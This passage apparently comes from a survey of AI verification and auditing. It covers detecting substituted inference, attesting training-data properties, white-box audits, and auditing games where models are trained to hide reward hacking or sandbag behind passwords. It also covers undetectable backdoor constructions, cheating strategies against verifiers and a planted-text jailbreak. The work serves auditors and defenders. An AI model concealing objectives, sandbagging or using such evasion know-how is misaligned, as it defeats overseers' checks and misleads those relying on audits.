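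The experiments report AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered model looks worse than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For 4-bit quantization, Token-DiFR exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits. A cheating provider can also adjust the temperature of a quantized model until its tokens are, on average, as probable as the real model's. This simple evasion defeated a test based on average probabilities, but Token-DiFR's accuracy remained high.

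A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. While processing a token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The provider compresses them into a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers, using a random projection that the verifier also knows. Such projections roughly preserve distances, so different activations usually produce different fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999.

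A fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations belong together. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the model it claims to serve over that text to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that still having to run the claimed model removes the incentive to cheat this way. But the provider, like the verifier, can process finished text faster than it could generate it, so it would still save some money. Where confidence matters most, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using fingerprints together with Token-DiFR, since Token-DiFR also checks how the provider chose the tokens.

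### What fits inside the tolerance

As in fairness audits, an allowance for honest error leaves room to cheat. With one of the three models in the DiFR experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a widely used software package produced deviations as large as those from compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. A verifier that accepts the package as honest will struggle to reject the compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main analysis. Even without it, when they allowed for different chips, Token-DiFR's average score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 after 10,000 tokens, although the simpler test of average probabilities could.

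Cheating is also harder to detect when a provider does it rarely. Suppose a verifier checks replies one by one and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a sample of 500 replies, it would flag about five from an honest provider. If a provider used a 4-bit copy of the model for 1% of its replies and the verifier caught every one, it would flag about ten. If the verifier treated ten or more flags as cheating, it would catch this provider only about half the time and wrongly accuse an honest one about 3% of the time.

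Token-DiFR works only if the provider lets customers set the seed and reveals how its software chooses tokens. Otherwise, customers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this zero-temperature method to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq came close to the uncompressed reference, and Silicon Flow matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but at least Cerebras and DeepInfra formatted conversations with an older template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could evade this check by serving the real model only at temperature zero.

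### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

Customers cannot recompute a model's replies if its weights are secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof instead. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, its number formats, its hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing tokens. While the model runs, the software records a trace of the inputs and results of its main calculations. Once the reply is finished, the provider commits to the trace. A hash (a digital fingerprint) of that commitment, the request and the reply then determines which steps the proof must cover, so the provider cannot pick them. Alternatively, an outsider can supply a random number after the commitment to select the steps.

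The proof shows that each selected step follows from its recorded inputs, within the rounding error allowed for that type of operation, and that the selected tokens satisfy the committed rule. The check takes each step's inputs from the trace, so rounding errors do not build up from step to step. Earlier proof systems avoided rounding differences by proving a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the model customers use.

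The proof shows the customer that the provider has a trace that fits the committed model and leads to this reply. It does not show which chip produced the trace, or when. A provider may draft a reply with a cheaper model and run the committed model over it later. This does not harm the customer, because every selected token must still be one that the committed model could have chosen under the rule.

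With the default settings, a provider can get almost half of the computation or almost half of the tokens wrong and still pass. The proof covers 105 random samples from each of three pools: the processing of the request, the computation of the reply and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad part with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that picks samples by hashing can keep making new commitments until the samples miss the bad part. Even with 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the life of the service, the chance of success stays below one in a trillion. Lowering the limit on undetected errors below one half requires more samples.

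| Bad share that can still pass | Samples per reply | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| just under 50% | 315 | 1× |
| just under 30% | 615 | about 2× |
| just under 20% | 981 | about 3× |
| just under 10% | 2,073 | about 7× |

Because multiplying by zero gives zero, a provider can skip half of the model's layers, record zeros for them and still pass almost every check. In one test this saved 38% of the computation, and the basic check marked only 0.01% of the work as bad. Song responded by counting a piece of work as bad if anything it depends on, up to three levels down, fails its check. A more elaborate version could avoid an estimated 70% of the work of processing a prompt, and the guarantee explicitly excludes it as too exotic. Nobody has measured how much this version would damage the replies.

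A provider could also skip some of the computation on long prompts undetected, because a model gives most earlier words so little weight that dropping them changes the result by less than the rounding error. At about 33,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which words to drop could skip about a third of the computation.

Proofs are still slow to produce. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, one proof took 570 seconds on a professional graphics card, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. The proof takes up eight mebibytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 11 seconds. This run used 153 samples and a random number supplied by an outsider. The outsider's number gives the provider less scope for retries, so fewer samples are needed. The largest model with a complete proof has four billion weights, but that proof covered only six samples, far too few for the guarantee. Recording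 the trace slowed the four-billion-weight model's service by 1–13%.

Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them all, so that proving doesn't cost the provider more than serving. A provider that cheats on one reply in 100 would then have to prove a false reply about once in every 10,000 replies, which may be enough to deter a covert prover.

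Soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions, and the analysis of the newest and fastest version is incomplete. Honest providers must also keep their rounding errors within the committed limits. With the default settings of PyTorch, a standard software library, rounding errors in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limits in three quarters of the checks on two operations, by a factor of up to 31. Such failures block honest providers' proofs but don't help cheating providers, and correcting the settings slowed the service by only 1–3%.

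The commitment also does not show that the committed model is the one the provider advertises. A provider could commit to a small model, sell it as a large one and correctly prove that every reply came from the committed model. Outside evaluators could guard against this by requiring a proof with every answer, which would show that their results apply to the committed model.

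## Inferring the make-up of training data from a model's weights

The audits described so far test what a model does. A regulator may also want to know about the lender's training data, for instance whether half of the past borrowers in it are women. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, would have required companies to track how representative their data were. The original proposal for the EU's AI Act required training data with "appropriate statistical properties". Duddu and colleagues point out that neither text explained how to check these properties of the data.

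The lender could show the regulator its data, but that data is private and commercially valuable. Duddu and colleagues therefore proposed property attestation, in which a developer proves a fact about its model or training data without revealing the data. They tried a statistical method and a cryptographic one, then combined them.

### Turning an attack into an audit

The statistical method comes from an attack called property inference. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) describes an attacker who uses a trained model to work out facts about the whole training set, such as the ratio of men to women. The strongest versions of the attack need the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. In an audit, however, a lender that wants the certificate has a reason to grant white-box access, and a buyer gets the weights anyway. Duddu and colleagues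 trust a regulator not to use the weights to extract other secrets from the data.

Suppose the lender claims that half of its training records come from women. The verifier needs its own records from the same population. It draws many datasets from them, some with 50% women and others with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and trains a small model on each. It collects the weights in each model's first layer, which acts directly on the applicant's details. Earlier work found that this layer reflects the make-up of the data better than later ones. Because the verifier knows the share of women in each model's training data, it can train a classifier to recognise first layers that fit the claim. Finally, it runs the classifier on the lender's first layer.

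The experiments used census records, X-rays of hands and a network of citations between computer science papers. The classifier often could not recognise an exact proportion, so Duddu and colleagues widened most of the claims. For example, a claim of 50% counts as true if the real share is 40%, 50% or 60%. The table shows how the classifier performed when nobody tried to fool it. The third column gives results with the threshold set so that 5% of false claims pass, and the fourth gives results with it set so that 5% of true claims fail.

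| Claim | Values that count as true | True claims accepted (5% of false ones pass) | False claims accepted (5% of true ones fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0% women | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Census, 50% women | 40–60% | 13% | 77% |
| Census, 50% white | 40–60% | 10% | 85% |
| X-rays, 30% female | 20–40% | 99% | 0% |
| X-rays, 50% female | 40–60% | 53% | 35% |
| Citations, average of 11 links per paper | 10–12 | 24% | 17% |
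| Citations, average of 17 links per paper | 16–17 | 100% | 0% |

The method works well at the extremes and poorly in the middle. If half of all lenders claiming 50% women were telling the truth, a verifier using the stricter threshold would reject 87% of the honest ones, and 28% of its certificates would still go to liars. The method probably works well at 0% because, when no record comes from a woman, an input that marks women is always zero and training never changes the weights attached to it. A small shift in the middle of the range has a much smaller effect on the weights. Yet a rule that training data should reflect the population will usually concern the middle, at least for sex.

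Training 1,000 of the verifier's models took between 50 minutes and three hours on one professional graphics card, and the verifier can reuse the classifier for other lenders that make the same claim. But these models were tiny; the census model had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. No regulator could afford to train 1,000 models the size of a modern chatbot to check one claim about the chatbot's training data.

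### Changing the first layer

A dishonest lender can also tamper with the layer that the classifier reads. Duddu and colleagues tested an attack in which the prover has no access to the verifier's classifier, so it trains an imitation. The prover then makes small changes to its model's first layer until the imitation accepts the model. If the changes reduce the model's accuracy, the prover keeps the new first layer fixed and retrains the other layers. In most settings, this brought accuracy back to within about two percentage points of the original.

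Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time for all nine claims about the citation network and for several of the claims about X-rays. Duddu and colleagues then used adversarial training, adding doctored models labelled as false claims to the classifier's training examples.

| Claim | Doctored models accepted, no defence | Doctored models accepted, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
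| Citations, all nine claims | 100% | 0% |
| X-rays, 50% female | 100% | 0% |
| X-rays, 60% female | 28% | 25% |
| Census, 50% white | 79% | 11% |
| Census, 60% white | 31% | 31% |
| Census, 80% white | 10% | 19% |

The paper concludes that adversarial training makes the method robust. The results support this for the citation network and almost all of the X-ray claims, at least against this attack, but not for the census. Elsewhere the paper sets the acceptable rate of false acceptances at 5%. With the defence in place, 15 of the 22 census claims exceeded that rate, and the worst reached 35%. In one case the defence made no difference, and in another the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

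The defence also made honest provers less likely to pass. For the claim that 60% of the X-rays came from female patients, the share of true claims accepted at the stricter threshold fell from 39% to 26%.

Even the zeros in the table show resistance to only one kind of attack, whereas soundness has to hold whatever the prover does. The classifier examines only the first layer, so the verifier learns nothing about the data used to train the other layers. A lender could train a model on balanced data, keep its first layer and retrain all the others on records of men. Because the first layer would still come from balanced data, nothing in it would lead the classifier to reject the model.

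### Checking the data without seeing them

The cryptographic method works directly on the training data. The lender splits every number in its dataset into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. Each server's shares reveal nothing about the data on their own, but together the servers can compute with the hidden numbers.

Take three records, marked 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, with arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. The lender could split the values 1, 0 and 1 like this:

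| Record | Hidden value | First server's share | Second server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Last digit of the total | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two totals, 9 and 3, add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, is the number of women. The real protocol uses much larger numbers, and the servers also compare the total with the required proportion under the same protection. The verifier combines their results and learns only whether the dataset passed.

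On its own, this check proves nothing about the model, because it never involves the model. A lender can pass with a dataset that has equal numbers of men and women, and sell a model that it trained on a different dataset with 90% men. The servers therefore also train a model themselves, using the same shares of the data that they counted and starting weights supplied by the lender. The verifier receives the finished weights. The lender takes no part after sending the shares, so it can't switch datasets between the count and the training.

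The second step, training, accounts for nearly all of the overhead. Counting the records required the servers to exchange about 0.01 gigabytes. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and required them to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, depending on the dataset and model. Ordinary training took roughly three to ten seconds per model for the same kinds of model, judging by the time needed to train the verifier's 1,000 models.

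Duddu and colleagues introduced the servers because a simpler arrangement, in which the lender and the verifier run the computation between them, is easy to cheat. Each side would end up with one bit, and the dataset would pass if the two bits differed, so a lender that knew its data would fail could flip its bit. Protocols that prevent this exist, but Duddu and colleagues judged them too inefficient. Their method instead assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not share what they hold. If the servers pool their shares, they can read the entire dataset. If one secretly works for the lender, it can change the result much as the lender could have. A verifier that distrusts the lender therefore has to make sure that the lender does not choose or pay the servers.

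If these assumptions hold, the method makes no errors about the dataset the lender submits, but the lender may have invented it. Duddu and colleagues reply that this is harmless because the servers still train the lender's model on data with the right proportions. That is true, but the certificate then describes records that may not correspond to any real borrowers. Luck and colleagues showed that forged data can also pass a standard statistical test. Even genuine data with the right proportions can produce an unfair model. If half the records belong to women but nearly all of those women were refused loans, the dataset passes and the model learns to refuse women.

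The link between the servers' model and the lender's own is also weak. Duddu and colleagues assume the lender reveals its training settings, so that the servers can reproduce its model exactly. The verifier then sends some inputs to both models and checks that the outputs agree. A small spot check like this can easily miss a rare disagreement. Even an honest lender's model may not match exactly, because secret sharing works with whole numbers and so rounds differently from ordinary training. Any tolerance for rounding could let a dishonest lender use a slightly different model. A simpler solution would be to certify the servers' model, whose weights the verifier already has, and require the lender to use it. The verifier would still have to check which model customers get.

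### Combining the two methods

The statistical method needs little computation but is inaccurate, while the cryptographic one is accurate but needs a lot. Duddu and colleagues propose starting with the statistical method and using the cryptographic one only when necessary. The verifier can do this in two ways.

An auditor checking lenders' claims about their training data can set the classifier's threshold so that only 5% of false claims pass. Lenders that pass get their certificate, and those that fail can ask for the cryptographic check, which takes much more computation. For the claim that 30% of X-rays are of female patients, the defended classifier accepts 99% of honest provers, so only 1% of them need the cryptographic check. For the claim that 50% of census records are of women, it accepts only 14%, so the other 86% still need it.

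Alternatively, the verifier can set the threshold so that only 5% of true claims fail. It allows no appeals, but it runs the cryptographic check on a random sample of the lenders it accepted. For the same census claim, 82% of false claims pass the defended classifier. If the verifier checks half of the accepted lenders, 41% of false claims still pass. To reduce that to 5%, it has to check 94% of them, which again saves very little.

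The first option is also riskier when the lender is malicious. Its 5% error rate applies to lenders that submit ordinary models. In the attack experiment, 22% of doctored models making this census claim passed the defended classifier, and under this option nobody checks them again. Random cryptographic checks on accepted lenders would help here too, because even a few could deter a covert prover if the penalty were large enough.

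Two of the same researchers soon turned to protected hardware, with new colleagues. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier statistical and cryptographic methods as often narrow, inefficient or inaccurate.

### Proofs for a verifier with its own samples

The verifier has a much easier task if it can draw random records from the lender's data. It can then check the share of women without a classifier. With 400 records, its estimate will be within about five percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, however large the dataset is.

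More complicated properties need more samples. Suppose a record can take n different values, one for every combination of age, income and postcode. Testing whether all n are equally common takes on the order of √n samples. Estimating how many of the n values occur at all takes about n/log n samples, nearly as many as there are values.

In *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, Chiesa and Gur (2017) asked whether an untrusted prover that knows the whole distribution could reduce these numbers. In their definition, the verifier draws samples, exchanges messages with the prover, and then accepts or rejects. Completeness applies to distributions that have the claimed property, and soundness applies only to those far from every distribution with that property. The verifier may accept or reject any other distribution.

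They found a property that takes about √n samples to test without help but only a fixed number, however large n is, after a single exchange with a prover. A reduction this large requires the verifier to keep its random choices secret, much as a fairness auditor does better by hiding its questions.

A dataset seller might use such a proof to show customers that its data contain patterns rather than uniform noise. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fixed number of samples is enough to verify this claim. The coin-toss test for two networks shows how this can work. The verifier secretly either draws a record from the data or picks one of the n values uniformly at random, then shows the result to the seller and asks where it came from. If the data are uniform, the seller can only guess. If they are far from uniform, a seller that knows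 how common each value is will be right more often than chance, and a few dozen rounds can reveal the difference.

The opposite claim, that the data are uniform, is much harder to prove. Chiesa and Gur showed that no written proof, however long, reduces the √n samples needed. The verifier already knows what a uniform distribution looks like, so it could write the honest prover's proof itself and learns nothing from receiving it.

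*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) extended the approach to several standard measures, including the number of values that occur and the distribution's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a record is. With two messages, the verifier needs roughly √n samples instead of n/log n, where n is the number of possible values. For a million possible values, this is on the order of a thousand samples instead of tens of thousands, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

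Canonne and colleagues question whether a verifier could get even that many. A customer who has not yet bought a dataset has no samples from it, and a seller that gives a thousand records to every prospective customer is giving away its product. They suggest that a small, fixed number of samples is more realistic, because the seller could commit to the dataset and then reveal a few records.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies similar ideas to trained models. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, whoever supplies a model has to prove that its error rate is close to the lowest that any model of a given type could achieve. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who has supposedly collected plenty of good data and trained a good model. If the seller claims that the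 model is right 80% of the time, the buyer can test this on a few hundred labelled examples of its own. It is harder to tell whether 80% is good, since a better model might have reached 95% on the same task.

For some types of model, the buyer can verify this with much less data than it would need to train a good model itself. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also found a type for which the buyer needs as many samples to verify a model as to train one, up to a logarithmic factor. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* shows that PAC verification is closely related to testing whether samples come from a specified distribution.

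Neither kind of proof ties a model to its training data. A lender can prove a true statement about one dataset and then train on another, just as it can after the cryptographic count. PAC verification checks only how well a model performs on the distribution from which the verifier draws its examples, so a lender that trained on forbidden records or copied a competitor's model would pass if the error rate was low enough. A low error rate may be all a buyer needs, but it does not help a regulator whose rule concerns the data.

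## What full access to the weights can and cannot reveal

Besides estimating how many women were in the training data, a regulator that holds the lender's weights can run the model in private as often as it likes, watch the calculations inside it and train it further. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need this kind of access.

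### Why auditors ask for the weights

An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might make the model fail. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each part of an input (the gradient), and use this to adjust the input step by step until the model fails. The method works so well that attackers use it even against models whose weights they lack. Several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who built them on an open model and then tried them on the closed one.

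Access to the weights can also help an auditor show that a model lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to please conservatives or liberals. Queries can turn up examples, but finding none is weak evidence about questions the auditor didn't ask. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both sides alike.

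Finally, an auditor with the weights can look for dormant abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of new training examples can undo almost all of that training. The auditor can therefore fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out what it can still do.

Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights, which would expose trade secrets and might let others misuse the model. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and propose precautions from other industries. Auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites, and follow confidentiality rules like those for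 financial auditors. The developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights on its servers and let auditors run white-box tests through an interface. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the numbers it might request, so someone would have to decide which requests to refuse. A dishonest developer could also put a different model behind the interface.

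*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and noting that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also says black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the provider keeps a separate model for auditors.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

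Researchers use auditing games to measure how much access helps. One group trains a model to misbehave in some secret way, and another group tries to discover it. In a 2025 game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to reward. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking such a model directly did not work, but sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. These tools break a model's activations down into features that a person can interpret, such as "criticism of government".

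One model and four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the secret cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

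With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. In this tool, a helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret.

White-box tools did worse. They helped on the easiest group of models, where they averaged a 46.9% success rate against 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features closely related to the hidden behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept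 asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Access to the weights seems to matter more when a model's account of itself is unreliable. In the *Pando* (2026) experiments, questioning a model worked at least as well as any white-box method if the model explained its decisions truthfully. If it gave no explanation or a false one, methods that use gradients to trace a decision back to parts of the input worked better than questioning.

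Newer tools may also extract more information from the weights. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. This method succeeded 59% of the time on the AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) exposes hidden behaviours by fine-tuning the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but the method still needs to be compared with others.

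Every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest developer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included honest models. Its red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged by performing below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team gave the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

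The auditors had 160 person-hours to prompt the models and examine their activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than random guessing would get on average. Simple classifiers applied to the activations detected deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd behavior also triggered them.

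Black-box auditors can fail just as badly. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extremists to commit violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician. Auditors using five kinds of scripted questioning detected nothing unless they already knew who the politician was. Even then, no technique exposed the models' loyalty in more than 17% of attempts.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally. White-box tools may also help with some behaviours and not others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), they helped an auditing agent find a planted racial bias, but one of them made the agent worse at finding an age bias.

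### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better tool might have found what these auditors missed. But cryptographers have proved that no efficient tool can detect some backdoors unless widely used assumptions in cryptography are wrong. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone control a model's output with a secret change to the input. Cruder backdoors already exist. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher planted text in public code repositories. The text became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass the model's safeguards.

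*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a backdoor and secretly sells applicants instructions for getting approved, such as which last digits to use in the loan amount. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past loans, but the altered applications are too rare among ordinary ones to affect the score.

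The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a check to the model that treats the main content of an application as the message and its least important digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever decision the company wants, and otherwise it decides as usual.

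An auditor who sends queries would have to find a valid signature. If one random string in 2¹²⁸ is valid, the auditor would need about 10³⁹ queries under the 3/f rule for spot checks. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help, because any efficient way to find such an input would also be a way to forge signatures. The proof requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it covers every kind of classifier. But the construction does not disguise the signature check, so an auditor who can read the weights might notice it.

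The second construction hides even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a type of model called random Fourier features. Before training, the company draws many random lists of numbers gᵢ and random shifts bᵢ, which then stay fixed. For an application x, the model computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the numbers in the two lists pairwise and adding up the results. Training only sets a weight for each cosine, and the model approves the loan if the weighted sum is positive.

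An honest company draws the numbers in gᵢ from the ordinary bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them so that adding a secret list of numbers to any application moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose the model has two cosines, 0.9 and −0.4, with weights of 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 1.4, so the model approves the loan. Adding the secret list changes the cosines to about −0.9 and 0.4 and the sum to about −1.4, so the model refuses the loan, and the same change turns refusals into approvals.

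An auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to distinguish the dishonest company's random numbers from an honest company's. That problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices, a problem that underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company reveals its random numbers. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the real data, so a proof of correct training would not reveal the backdoor unless it covered how the company drew those numbers.

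This result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and never trained. A similar construction, based on a different assumption, covers a second type of one-layer network. Developers usually train every layer of a modern model, and the proof does not show that the backdoor would survive this. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract to find what was changed and then use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides.

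Undetectable backdoors are still a serious problem for certification. A regulator might want proof that a model is robust, meaning that no tiny change to an application can reverse its decision. Suppose someone invents a training method that always produces robust models, and a dishonest company finds a way to plant an undetectable backdoor in the method. The company's model can then be fooled on every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one, so the regulator would need evidence about how the company trained the model.

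Bogdanov and colleagues showed that backdoors can also be undetectable in a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets the company make large changes to an input, such as an image, while barely changing the model's output. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve differences between inputs, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range.

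The guarantee holds against detectors with unlimited computing power. Such a detector could find a pair of inputs that the model confuses, but honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too. The detector may still do slightly better than guessing, by a margin that shrinks as the compression increases. If the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, the margin could be about ten percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

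In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give a weaker guarantee, that backdoors in standard pre-trained image classifiers can be hidden from efficient detectors, though not necessarily from all detectors. They recommend more work on neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 result had already worked on such a defence with new colleagues. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare the defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

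The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 (87), then 45 − 60 (−15, which becomes 85), and finally 87 + 85 (172, which becomes 72). If errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong final answer very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

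A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, such as a credit score, if the true score is close to a linear function of the applicant's details. To score a suspicious application, the defender picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with it. Each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random application, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect either. If they lie four and five steps away and the model scores them 640 and 650, extending the line gives 600 for the suspicious application. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, never using the model's own score for the suspicious application.

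The method only requires querying the model, but the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test on a random sample. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed and be right in assuming that the true scores are nearly linear. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees, which reach a decision after a few questions.

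Extending the line also magnifies errors. If the scores of 640 and 650 are each off by one point in opposite directions, the estimate can be off by nine. For applications described by 20 numbers, the basic theorem guarantees a result within ten points only if the original model is within 0.025 points of the truth on almost all applications. Few real lending models could meet that standard. A second theorem shows that errors are magnified less if the noise in the true scores is not chosen maliciously.

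Neither the impossibility result nor the defence yet fully applies to ordinary large language models. The signature construction shows in principle why queries alone cannot rule out a backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that backdoors in language models can be undetectable even to auditors with the weights. The proof holds only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful, encryption-like disguise. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical. As for the defence, nobody has shown that good replies to prompts follow a linear rule or any of the other patterns its proofs require.

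Experiments on language models offer some support for removal without detection. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging in the short term, although password-locked models may be easier to unlock than others.

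A malicious developer could try to make a backdoor survive further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under standard training by gradient descent. An auditor who found that training could not change a model would probably become suspicious, but the backdoor would still be there.

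### Comparing a model with its original

Some white-box tests look for differences between a model and the one it came from. People often download open models, strip out the training that makes them refuse harmful requests (known as abliteration), and upload the result. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested whether a platform could recognise such models from their weights before letting anyone use them.

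The audit combines two measurements, both of which need a trusted copy of the original model as a reference. The first measures how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests are along a direction linked to refusal, then divides the uploaded model's result by the reference's. This ratio is near 1 if the refusal training is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it. The second subtracts one model's weights from the other's and checks how much of the difference is concentrated in a single pattern, as it tends to be after a targeted edit.

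Hurtado tried the audit on 57 stripped models and 37 models with harmless changes. Its AUC was 0.95, and at the chosen threshold it caught 53 of the stripped models and wrongly flagged five of the others. Hurtado also tested an honest mistake about the reference by comparing a stripped chat model with an earlier version from before its chat training, and the weight measurement still flagged the stripped model.

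A dishonest uploader can defeat the audit without any training by lying about which model is the original. If the uploader names the stripped model as its own reference, the ratio is exactly 1 and the difference in weights is zero. Naming another stripped model from the same family also worked both times Hurtado tried it. The platform must therefore get the reference from a source it trusts, such as a file signed by the original publisher or one with a history attested by protected hardware. Even with a genuine reference, a developer who knows how a detector works can train a model to pass it, much as a prover could doctor a model's first layer to fool the classifier that checked its training data.

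A signed reference protects a platform from dishonest uploaders, but it is less useful to a regulator auditing the publisher. The signature shows only that the publisher released that file. If the publisher planted a backdoor in the original, the reference contains it too, and comparing the audited model with the reference will not reveal it.

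## Proof-of-learning and the forged training records that passed it

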